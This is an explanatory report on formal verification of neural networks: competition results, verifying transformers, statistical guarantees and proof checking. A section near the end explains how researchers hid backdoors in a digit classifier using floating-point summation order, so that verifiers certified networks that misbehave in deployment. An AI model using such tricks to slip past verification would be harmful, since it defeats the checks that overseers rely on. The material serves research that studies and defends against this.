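The specification in these proofs depends on the generator, a trained network that has no specification of its own. The proofs cover only the images the generator can produce, which may differ from what a camera will see. For example, they do not cover rain at night if the generator never produces it. A violation can also come from an error in the generator, such as showing a vehicle 25 metres away when the input distance was 20 metres.

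Geometry can sometimes replace the generator. The MetaRoom benchmark uses detailed three-dimensional scans of rooms to work out how the picture changes when a robot's camera moves. The best tools proved 93 of its 100 properties, but the camera movements are tiny, such as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees.

For text, even the idea of a small change is unclear, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The safeNLP benchmark contains two small classifiers. One detects when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human, since EU legislation requires an honest answer, and the other detects medical queries. The proposers proceeded as follows:

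1. They took a sentence that the classifier should recognise and produced variants with the same meaning, by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it.
2. They used another model, Sentence-BERT, to turn each variant into a vector, here with 30 numbers.
3. They drew the smallest box that contains all these vectors.
4. They required the classifier to recognise every point in the box.

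The two best tools settled all 1,080 problems. They proved 418 and found violations in the other 662, even though the proposers had trained the classifiers to be robust in such boxes.

Both violations and proofs are hard to interpret for real sentences. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, and two variants lay at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The box would also contain (0, 1), which might correspond to no sentence or to one with a different meaning. With 30 numbers, a box has about a billion corners and only a handful of known variants inside it. A violation may therefore occur at a point that matches no sentence a user could type. A proof may also fail to cover a new paraphrase, because the paraphrase's vector may lie outside the box.

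Cordeiro and colleagues are therefore right about systems whose inputs are measurements, such as aircraft controllers and credit models. People can state useful properties of these systems, and poor languages have made that harder than necessary. For pictures and text, a better language makes it easier for users to write the box or the generator into a query, but it does not show whether either one matches the meaning they care about.

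### Whether people understand what they specify

Supporters of formal specifications often say that people can read them and judge whether they are right. Siu, Leahy and Mann tested this claim in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023). They used signal temporal logic, which adds numbers and time limits to the temporal logic that shields use. A formula might require an agent to stay more than 2 squares from its opponent for the next 20 steps and to reach the flag within that time.

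In one study, 62 participants, some of whom knew formal methods, judged whether specifications for an agent in a simple game of capture the flag would keep the agent safe and let it complete its task. On average they were right 45 per cent of the time. They tended to accept specifications, so they did better on valid ones than on faulty ones. They were about as confident when wrong as when right, and overconfidence was especially common among those who knew formal methods.

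In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), Hurley, Paleja and colleagues tried to improve these judgements through active learning, in which people work on a problem themselves instead of only reading about it. Average accuracy was 65 per cent and did not differ significantly among people who had no active learning, those who had it, and those who also received feedback.

Both studies used one logic and a game, so the figures may not apply to a bank's monotonicity rule, which is shorter and has no time limits. But the bias towards accepting specifications is worrying, because reviews are meant to find faulty ones. The bias is also a reason to use tools that show people concrete cases. A reviewer who misreads a formula may still notice that a counterexample, given in metres, describes a car in a safe position.

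### Language models as authors

Language models can already draft specifications. Amazon's checker for chatbot answers uses language models to turn policy documents into rules. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2024) had language models translate descriptions of what code should do into conditions on its output. These conditions caught 64 real bugs from the history of Java projects, so a specification can be useful without being complete.

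*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test. It contains 189 programming tasks in Lean, and a specification counts as correct only if it accepts every right output and no wrong one. The best model managed this for about half of the tasks. Models have improved greatly since, so that figure is probably out of date. The benchmark also judged specifications against reference answers, which a company does not have when it wants a specification for a new system.

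Galois expects cheap AI-written proofs to lead to the rapid verification of compilers and similar software, after which the lack of specifications will hold up further progress. Its account of work with clients shows why better drafting of specifications may not be enough. When Galois asks a client whether a system should be allowed to behave in a certain way, the client has typically never considered the situation. When it reports that a system departs from its specification, the client often replies that the difference doesn't matter, or that the design changed six months ago. A language model could find such cases faster than a consultant, but the client would still have to decide each one before the model could write the formula.

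## Can solvers cope with realistic models?

Once a client has decided what a system should do, a tool still has to check the system in a reasonable time. In 2022, Bardin and colleagues hoped to verify networks with millions of nodes. Verifiers have since proved properties of an image network with 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but they still fail on many questions about networks with 70,000. Difficulty depends more on the property being checked and the network's design than on its size.

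### A SAT formula as a network

The proof that verification is NP-complete uses one ReLU for each clause of a SAT formula, which works as long as every input is 0 or 1. But verifiers usually let inputs take any value in a range, which can make an unsatisfiable formula look satisfiable. An example is

(a or b) and (not a or b) and (a or not b) and (not a or not b)

Each clause rules out one of the four true/false combinations, so none is left. Written as inequalities, the clauses become a + b ≥ 1, (1 − a) + b ≥ 1, a + (1 − b) ≥ 1 and (1 − a) + (1 − b) ≥ 1, and a = b = 0.5 satisfies all four.

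The network therefore needs a second output that is 0 only when every input is 0 or 1. For the input a, the expression ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output is the sum of these expressions over all the inputs. At a = b = 0.5 it equals 1, so a query that requires it to be at most 0 excludes that point.

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester used this method to build 100 VNN-COMP test problems from random formulas with 2 to 100 variables. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all of them in 2026. PyRAT, which came third overall, proved only 39 of the 50 unsatisfiable cases, and NNV, which came fifth, proved none. A modern SAT solver can solve formulas of this size almost instantly, so translating them into networks made them much harder to solve.

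Only experiments can show how verifiers perform on trained networks. The worst-case result does not identify which networks are slow to verify, and trained networks may look nothing like those that encode formulas.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is the broadest such experiment. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. The organisers run every tool on Amazon cloud machines of equal cost. In 2026, ten of the thirteen tools used a machine whose graphics processor has 24 gigabytes of memory.

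A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. A benchmark with 12 instances therefore counts as much as one with 1,080.

The table gives unscaled counts for the main track, which had 3,373 instances.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
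| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 (94%) |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 (92%) |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 (79%) |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 (78%) |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 (46%) |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool by Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, and runs without a graphics processor. It searches for a counterexample with a standard attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if neither is enough. It found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 per cent as many proofs, so the more elaborate methods help mainly with proofs.

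Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built the verifier Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines known techniques, including bound propagation and MILP, with a branch-and-bound solver that may be new. It solved more than twice as many instances as nnenum, an older tool from the same university, though nnenum ran without a graphics processor and entered fewer benchmarks. Building a competitive verifier now takes far less work, which should make it easier to try new ideas.

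Kaulen and colleagues used the same scoring and hardware in 2025, but comparing totals across the two years would be misleading because their main track had 16 benchmarks and the 2026 track had 24. Progress is clearest on ACAS Xu, where three tools settled all 186 instances in 2026 and the winner needed about two seconds for many of them.

### What the instances contain

The 94 per cent total does not estimate how often a verifier would succeed on a typical model. Almost a third of the instances come from safeNLP, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters. The competing teams also vote on which benchmarks belong in the main track, and can tune their tools to benchmarks that return year after year.

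Benchmark proposers often choose hard instances, which makes verifiers look worse than they would on ordinary images. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed images that plain CROWN could verify. One benchmark of certified networks deliberately includes many slow cases, and α,β-CROWN settled 63 per cent of its 60 instances. It settled 95 per cent on the full test sets for the same networks, with a longer time limit.

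Other choices make the problems easier. The vision transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Each pixel value may change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. The camera movements in MetaRoom are also tiny. The object detector in the YOLO benchmark takes images of 52 by 52 pixels and has a much smaller network in place of the main part of the original.

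The next table shows how little the number of parameters reveals about difficulty. Each result gives proofs first and counterexamples second.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 275 | 80 | 68 + 12 | 0 + 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 + 47 | 54 + 38 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Malware detection | 0.1–1.5 million | 150 | 121 + 29 | 120 + 29 |
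| Binarised traffic-sign networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 + 36 | 0 + 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 + 33 | 0 + 33 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 + 0 | 0 + 0 |

The benchmark for VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, is the best evidence that verifiers can handle a large network, but it has only 18 instances, and some of them change only a single pixel. α,β-CROWN left 209 instances unsolved in the main track. Of these, 190 came from five benchmarks of much smaller image classifiers, and 77 of those 190 involved vision transformers.

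### Unstable neurons and the size of the region

The number of unstable neurons is a better guide to difficulty. The small network from earlier has h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and y = h₁ + h₂. If each input can change by up to 0.1 around the point x₁ = 0.8, x₂ = 0.5, both ReLUs receive inputs between 0.1 and 0.5, so both are on and y is exactly 2x₁ − 1. If each input can change by up to 0.2, the ReLUs receive inputs between −0.1 and 0.7, so each could be on or off. The verifier may then have to consider four cases, although the network is the same.

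A change to one pixel may leave almost every neuron of a huge network stable, whereas in Manino's encoded formulas the inputs cover their whole range and every neuron that computes a clause is unstable.

In the Relusplitter benchmark, Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen test this effect by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. For example, if a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3, its output is z. The rewritten network can compute the same value as 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z), in which both ReLUs are unstable. On a mixture of original and rewritten networks, SuperSimple solved 52 of 120 instances, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved them all. Conversely, a developer could train a network to have few unstable neurons so that it is easier to verify.

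Verifying a large network still takes a lot of memory. Bound propagation stores coefficients that relate one layer's values to another's. A full table relating 100,000 neurons to 100,000 earlier values has 10 billion entries, or 40 gigabytes at 32 bits each, which is more than the competition's graphics processors can hold. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) notes that standard implementations need these tables and the network's weights to fit on one processor. It adapts two techniques used to train large models to spread the data over several processors. This removes a memory limit but does not reduce the number of cases.

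### Controllers that must be safe everywhere

Even a tiny network that controls a machine can be hard to verify, because the property must hold over a large set of states. In the drone benchmark, the developers trained a controller together with a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a value that is lowest at the target. If every step the controller takes lowers this value, the drone moves towards its target. Proving that one step lowers the value from every state in a region therefore covers flights of any length, as long as the drone cannot leave that region.

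The drone's state has six variables. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, and no other tool could prove any. However, a small neural network approximates the physics of flight, so the proofs apply to that approximation. A related benchmark, cersyve, checks safety over the whole state space for systems with two to six state variables. Three tools solved all 12 of its instances, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six.

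Many real controllers have few inputs, so these results are more relevant to practice than one would expect from the parameter counts. They also support Tacchella's reply at Dagstuhl that useful applications do not always need large models.

### Choosing better splits

Branch and bound can waste hours if it splits on the wrong neurons early in the search. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that tries several splits before choosing one. In the Marabou version, the solver picks ten candidate neurons, splits each one provisionally, splits again within each case, and counts how many other neurons become stable.

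If a split makes *a* neurons stable in one case and *b* in the other, its score is *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). A split that makes five neurons stable in each case scores 2.3, while one that makes nine stable in one case and one in the other scores 0.8. The formula gives the balanced split a higher score because an unbalanced one leaves a case almost as hard as the original problem.

Davis and colleagues report that their method solves up to 57 per cent more instances. That figure comes from one benchmark, where Marabou solved 47 of 235 instances with the method and 30 without it. On four sets of 500 queries about handwritten digits, the change ranged from three fewer solved to eleven more. With the method, α,β-CROWN, which already looked one split ahead, solved two more instances across six benchmarks and was 15 to 24 per cent faster on proofs that needed branch and bound.

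The extra work saves time mainly on hard queries. One query about a database index took 66 seconds instead of 538, but an easy query took 2.5 seconds instead of 0.2. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) also uses trial splits to learn facts that help in the rest of the search. With this addition, Marabou proved more properties on every benchmark tested, including 35 more on handwritten digits.

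These are useful gains, but a single extra neuron that needs splitting can cancel out a twofold speed-up.

### Why transformers are harder

Language models are transformers, whose central operation, attention, is harder to bound than a ReLU. For each token (a word or part of a word), attention scores every token it can draw on, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the tokens' values.

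Suppose two tokens each have a score between 0 and 1. The first token's weight is e^s₁/(e^s₁ + e^s₂), and both weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73. If both tokens have the value 10, their weighted average is always 10, because the weights add up to 1. A verifier that bounds the weights separately ignores this constraint, so it can only place the average between 5.4 and 14.6. The next layer then starts from this wider range.

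Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a transformer, adds another difficulty because it divides by a quantity that depends on the input. The competition's vision transformers replace it with a simpler operation that uses fixed numbers after training. Ordinary language models don't have this simplification.

ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's proposers had removed images for which an attack found a counterexample, so the benchmark is poorly suited to exposing a wrong proof.

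### Proofs about parts of GPT-2

The most detailed verification results for transformers are for versions of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The smallest version has 124 million parameters and 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads that compute separate weighted averages. Most of the proofs cover only a small part of the model.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) bounds the contribution of a single head in one chosen direction, for example towards one next word over another. The bounds treat the final layer normalisation as fixed. According to the paper, nobody has established how quickly the errors of the usual transformer verifiers shrink as the allowed region gets smaller.

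*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) verifies attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, using a method that tracks how the values for different tokens depend on one another. On the second layer of GPT-2 medium, a larger version, this was the only sound method tested to certify more than a trivial share of 384 queries. CROWN did better than crude interval bounds on small models but worse on GPT-2, so a verifier's performance on small networks may not carry over to larger ones.

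Researchers often interpret a language model through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a short list of features with readable labels. The interpretation is reliable only if the autoencoder can accurately reconstruct the original state from these features. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) bounds the largest reconstruction error when words are replaced with synonyms.

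In an early layer of GPT-2, the proven error was typically below 1 in each of the 768 numbers in the state. This error is not small, because changes in wording shifted the model's own state by similar amounts. The proven errors grew in later layers. Attacks also found larger errors there, so loose bounds were not the only cause. Training an autoencoder to be easier to verify reduced the proven error by about 90 per cent, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest.

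The verifier may have failed to prove robustness partly because GPT-2 is not always robust. Replacing one word with a synonym changed the model's predicted next token in 21 per cent of cases.

Ladner and Althoff check each layer separately because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". For each layer, they build a region around the states that altered sentences produced, instead of calculating every state the allowed inputs could produce. Their proofs therefore do not connect the original text to the model's answer.

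They hope to close this gap with compositional proofs. One proof would show that the first few layers always produce states in some region, and the next would start from that region. This avoids analysing the whole network at once, but the next proof may fail if the region records only each neuron's range and not how the neurons depend on one another. NeuralSAT's developers are also working on GPT models, with a method called ZonoGPT.

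### All possible texts

Even a perfect verifier for GPT-2 would need a manageable set of inputs. The model has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that a verifier that can only run the model has to try every text in the worst case. It recommends limiting proofs to sets with a simple structure, such as all texts that match a pattern.

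This limit, like Agarwal's theorem about tests, does not apply to verifiers that use the weights. Such verifiers usually define a region around the vectors that represent words, much like the boxes in safeNLP. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for proving fairness and robustness in language models, where swapping in a synonym can change a prediction. Such proofs cover variations of a particular text, but a company that deploys a chatbot has to worry about every text a user might type.

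### Statistical guarantees

Some methods avoid analysing the network and run it many times instead. They can therefore handle much larger models, but their guarantees are weaker.

Randomised smoothing is the best-known example for robustness. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that this answer cannot change as long as the total change to the image is smaller than

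R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and p is a lower limit on the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common class. This limit must be above 0.5. The function Φ⁻¹ converts p into a number of standard deviations. The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

Suppose 1,000 noisy copies all get the same class. With 99.9 per cent confidence, p is then at least 0.993, and Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.46. If σ is 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, R is about 0.62. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, this radius covers every change of up to about 2.8/255 per value. For a VGG-16 input, which has 150,528 values, it covers only changes of up to about 0.4/255 per value.

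The calculation makes no assumptions about the network's design, so it works for transformers as well as ReLU networks. But the guarantee applies to the vote over noisy copies of the input, not to the original network's answer. Each certified prediction also requires running the network many times, and noise makes images harder to classify.

Two tools in the competition, NNV and its successor n2v, can also use conformal prediction. In the simplest version, the user draws 999 random inputs from the allowed region and records the largest change in the output. The probability that the next random input causes no larger change is then at least 99.9 per cent, averaged over repeated use of the method. The method works for networks too large for exact analysis.

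Such a guarantee suits random sensor noise but offers little protection against an attacker, who looks for the rare inputs that break the rule. The one-neuron network that violated its limit on one input in 5,000 could easily pass. Randomised smoothing protects better against attackers because it randomly samples the noise, and its guarantee covers every sufficiently small change to the image, including one an attacker chooses.

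### The distance to current language models

Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 8,000 times as many as the smallest GPT-2 and more than 10 million times as many as the competition's vision transformers. Faster hardware and better splitting will not close this gap soon, especially since the proofs about GPT-2 mostly concern single layers or heads.

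The safeNLP proposal suggests using small verified networks as filters for larger language systems. A developer could prove that a filter recognises a medical query and a defined set of variations on it, then send those queries to a human or a fixed reply. The proof would not cover the language model's responses to queries that the filter lets through.

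## Can the proofs themselves be trusted?

A company that puts a verified filter in front of its chatbot depends on the verifier's answer. If the answer is "violated", the company can confirm it by running the filter on the counterexample. If the answer is "holds", most verifiers supply nothing anyone can check. The verifier may have a bug, or it may have proved the property for a slightly different network, because verifiers usually model the network with exact real numbers, while the computer running it rounds.

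### How rounding changes a sum

Networks often use a 32-bit number format with about seven significant digits. In this format, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. The result of a sum then depends on the order:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

The 64-bit format gives 1 both times, but has the same problem with numbers above about 9 quadrillion.

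A neuron may add up hundreds of products. A graphics processor splits such a sum into parts and adds them in parallel. According to *No Soundness in the Real World*, the order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch, and it can vary unpredictably.

In an ordinary network, rounding differences are usually tiny, and a verifier can allow for them by proving a property with a margin. If the correct class provably leads by at least 0.01, rounding errors of 0.0001 cannot change the prediction. Without such a margin, they can, and in 2025 Shanmugavelu and colleagues produced adversarial inputs just by reordering a network's operations.

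### Networks that pass verification and fail in use

An attacker can make the effect of rounding much larger. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard showed how to find inputs that prove a verifier unsound, and did so for two verifiers. Their attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network calculate with different precision. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues attacked the verifier's own arithmetic with a network that causes numerical errors in a MILP solver. In later tests, this network also caused wrong results in other tools that rely on optimisation, but not in those that use only bound propagation.

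Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, who wrote *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploited the difference between the exact network and the one in use. They took a classifier of handwritten digits with 98.11 per cent accuracy and added a backdoor, a hidden part that makes it give wrong answers. A single neuron controls the backdoor by computing a sum such as

1 + 1 + … + 1 (512 times) + ω − ω

where ω is so large that ω + 1 rounds to ω. From left to right, the sum is 512. If ω comes first, every 1 disappears and the sum is 0, which activates the backdoor.

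Whether such a network works therefore depends on the machine rather than the picture. Using PyTorch on a GPU, one version was 0.11 per cent accurate when it processed one picture at a time and 98.11 per cent accurate when it processed ten at a time.

Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier set-ups, including several versions of β-CROWN. All ten detected the easiest backdoor, but six missed a harder one. All ten missed both the hardest backdoor, which uses the sum above, and one that reacts to the difference between 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. The hardest backdoor stayed inactive in all eight environments they tried, but a machine that adds the terms in a particular order would activate it.

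These networks were built deliberately, so they are little evidence of how often a proof about an honestly trained network fails. They matter most to someone who verifies a model from a supplier they don't trust.

Bound propagation would catch the backdoors if it used the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the machine that runs the network. This is possible when that machine always calculates in the same way. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover every possible order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst one is NP-hard. A more precise verifier would not help, because it would still describe the network in exact arithmetic. VNN-LIB 2.0 lets users state which number type a proof should cover, but Roy and colleagues point out that ONNX has no formal definition of what a network computes.

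### Which counterexamples count

Rounding can also affect whether a "violated" result holds. In the 2025 verification competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. They published two sets of results, one counting only exact violations and one allowing an error of up to a millionth.

Allowing for numerical error when checking a counterexample can make a true property look false. For example, the one-neuron network y = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), with x₁ between 0 and 0.5 and x₂ between 0 and 1, never outputs more than 1. It outputs exactly 1 at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0. That point satisfies the claim that y ≤ 1, but a judge who allows an error of a millionth would accept it as a counterexample and penalise every tool that had proved the claim.

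Ladner and colleagues therefore changed the rule in 2026. The input of a counterexample must now satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment and compare the output with the specification. An exact violation proves that any tool that answered "holds" was wrong. If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earns its points, but the organisers do not penalise tools that answered "holds". They concede that their environment also rounds, so borderline cases could turn out differently elsewhere.

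### Wrong verdicts in the competition

The table shows how many wrong or unsupported answers each tool gave in the main track. A dash means the tool did not compete.

| Tool | 2025, exact violations only | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
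| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |

These counts include "violated" answers without a valid counterexample. Such answers are less dangerous than a false "holds", because a user can detect them by running the network. Agate is an early version of a new tool, and a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. Its developer, David Shriver, has since fixed the bug.

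SobolBox can be wrong even without a bug, because it searches for the highest and lowest outputs by sampling and optimisation and reports "holds" if it finds no violation. Its developer therefore describes these "holds" results as unsound.

Error rates vary widely among established verifiers. In 2026, about 3 per cent of NeuralSAT's answers and 4 per cent of nnenum's were wrong or unsupported, compared with one in 3,165 for α,β-CROWN. Of NeuralSAT's 94 errors, 86 came from safeNLP, the benchmark of small text classifiers. The penalties left NeuralSAT with a score of zero on that benchmark, despite 963 accepted answers.

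The true number of false proofs may be higher, because the organisers usually cannot tell that an answer of "holds" is wrong if every tool misses the counterexample.

### Tests with known answers

The SAT ReLU benchmark offers a way around this problem because its networks encode logical formulas with known answers. Anyone can therefore recognise a false proof, even if no tool finds the counterexample. The competition does not yet score answers this way, but Ladner and colleagues say the organisers will explore it. In 2026, all 14 of SuperSimple's errors and CORA's only error were on this benchmark.

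The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench, which contains counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. On its 60 instances, NeuralSAT made eight errors. α,β-CROWN made one and missed first place on the benchmark because of it. CORA found none of the hidden counterexamples, but it made no errors because it left those instances undecided.

ACT's developers run the network on sample inputs and check that the values fall within the limits the verifier has computed. Any value outside its limits reveals a bug, so the test does not require known answers.

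Explanation tools need similar tests. Marques-Silva warns that the guarantees of logical explanations matter only if developers can check the software for bugs. He cites a 2025 study in which he, Xuanxiang Huang, Yacine Izza and Alexey Ignatiev found bugs in PyXAI, a publicly available explainer.

An explanation that leaves out a needed feature is easy to refute. In the earlier loan example, if a tool claimed that a high income alone guarantees approval, a user could run the model on a high earner with high debt and no job, and see a refusal. An explanation that includes an unnecessary feature is harder to refute, because the user needs a proof that the remaining features are sufficient.

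Tests like these help developers find bugs, but a verifier that passes them all can still be wrong about the next network.

### Proofs that a small program can check

SAT solvers avoid this difficulty by writing down a proof of each "unsatisfiable" answer. Take the four clauses from the previous section:

(a or b) and (not a or b) and (a or not b) and (not a or not b)

The proof has two steps:

1. If b is false, the first clause forces a to be true and the second forces it to be false. So b must be true.
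2. If b is true, the third clause forces a to be true and the fourth forces it to be false. So no assignment works.

A program can check each step just by drawing forced conclusions, which is much simpler than searching for the proof. SAT solvers routinely produce such proofs, and the SAT Competition has required them for years.

Proofs about networks also need arithmetic. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extends the verifier Marabou to produce proofs. Each proof is a tree of case splits, and every branch ends with a list of multipliers that shows why that case contains no counterexample.

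The earlier network with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and y = h₁ + h₂ shows how this works. The claim was that y never exceeds 1.2. When both neurons are on, the equations are

h₁ − x₁ + x₂ = 0

h₂ − x₁ − x₂ + 1 = 0

y − h₁ − h₂ = 0

The multipliers for this case are 1, 1 and 1, so the checker adds the equations and gets y − 2x₁ + 1 = 0. A counterexample would need y above 1.2, and x₁ is at most 1, so the left-hand side would be greater than 0.2 and could not equal 0. This rules out the case. In larger networks the multipliers can be any numbers. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

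The checker confirms that the tree starts from the right query, that every split covers both states of a ReLU, and that the multipliers at the end of each branch give a contradiction. Some limits depend on the ReLU and can't be derived from the equations alone. For example, h₂ ≤ 1 because the neuron's input is at most 1. The proof can record these limits as separate steps, which the checker compares with a short list of permitted rules.

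### What proofs cost

Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 queries about the ACAS Xu networks. Marabou returned "no counterexample" for 113 of them. Producing the proofs added 5.7 per cent to the running time on average, and checking a proof was usually much faster than the original verification.

The proofs had more than 1.46 million branch ends, and the check failed at 77 of them, spread over 16 queries. The SMT solver cvc5 then proved each of the 77 cases in under 20 seconds. Marabou's answers were therefore right, even though some of its proofs contained errors. This suggests that a fast verifier could do most of the proving and a more precise solver could repair the few faulty steps.

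The figure of 5.7 per cent understates the overhead of producing proofs, because Isac and colleagues switched off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce them. The proofs also don't cover Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the query before the search begins. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) confirms that verifiers are slower without such optimisations, and adds that large proofs take up a lot of memory. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports a way to shrink proofs by 37 to 82 per cent on average and reduce checking time by 30 to 88 per cent. Some proofs may have to be long, because a method that always produced short ones would prove that NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt.

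Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs in the competition as a longer-term goal. Requiring them now would exclude many tools, since few verifiers can produce proofs. Isac and colleagues designed their method for verifiers that use simplex, while the best competitors use bound propagation on GPUs. In principle, α,β-CROWN could save the slopes and multipliers behind each bound so that a checker could recompute it. But β-CROWN can explore hundreds of thousands of cases for a single property, so the records could be very large. Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer, who work on NeuralSAT, have also published a method for generating and checking proofs.

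### Who checks the checker

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that proofs remove the need to verify the verifier, which is usually too complex to verify. Only the much simpler proof checker then needs to be correct. But Marabou's original checker, written in C++, was also open to doubt, partly because it rounds numbers as the verifier does. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The replacement's developers proved properties of the checker and the mathematics behind it, including Farkas' lemma.

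Greater reliability usually makes checking slower, so *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) offers several modes. Users can choose faster data structures that lack a correctness proof, or accept parts of a proof without checking them.

Even a fully checked proof describes the network in exact arithmetic. The hardest backdoored network from Szász and colleagues could receive a flawless proof, because it behaves normally in exact arithmetic. To rule out such a backdoor, the proof would have to account for every rounding step on the machine in use. This is most realistic for a small network, such as one from ACAS Xu, on a processor that always adds numbers in the same order. It would be much harder for an online service whose GPUs process requests in batches of varying size.
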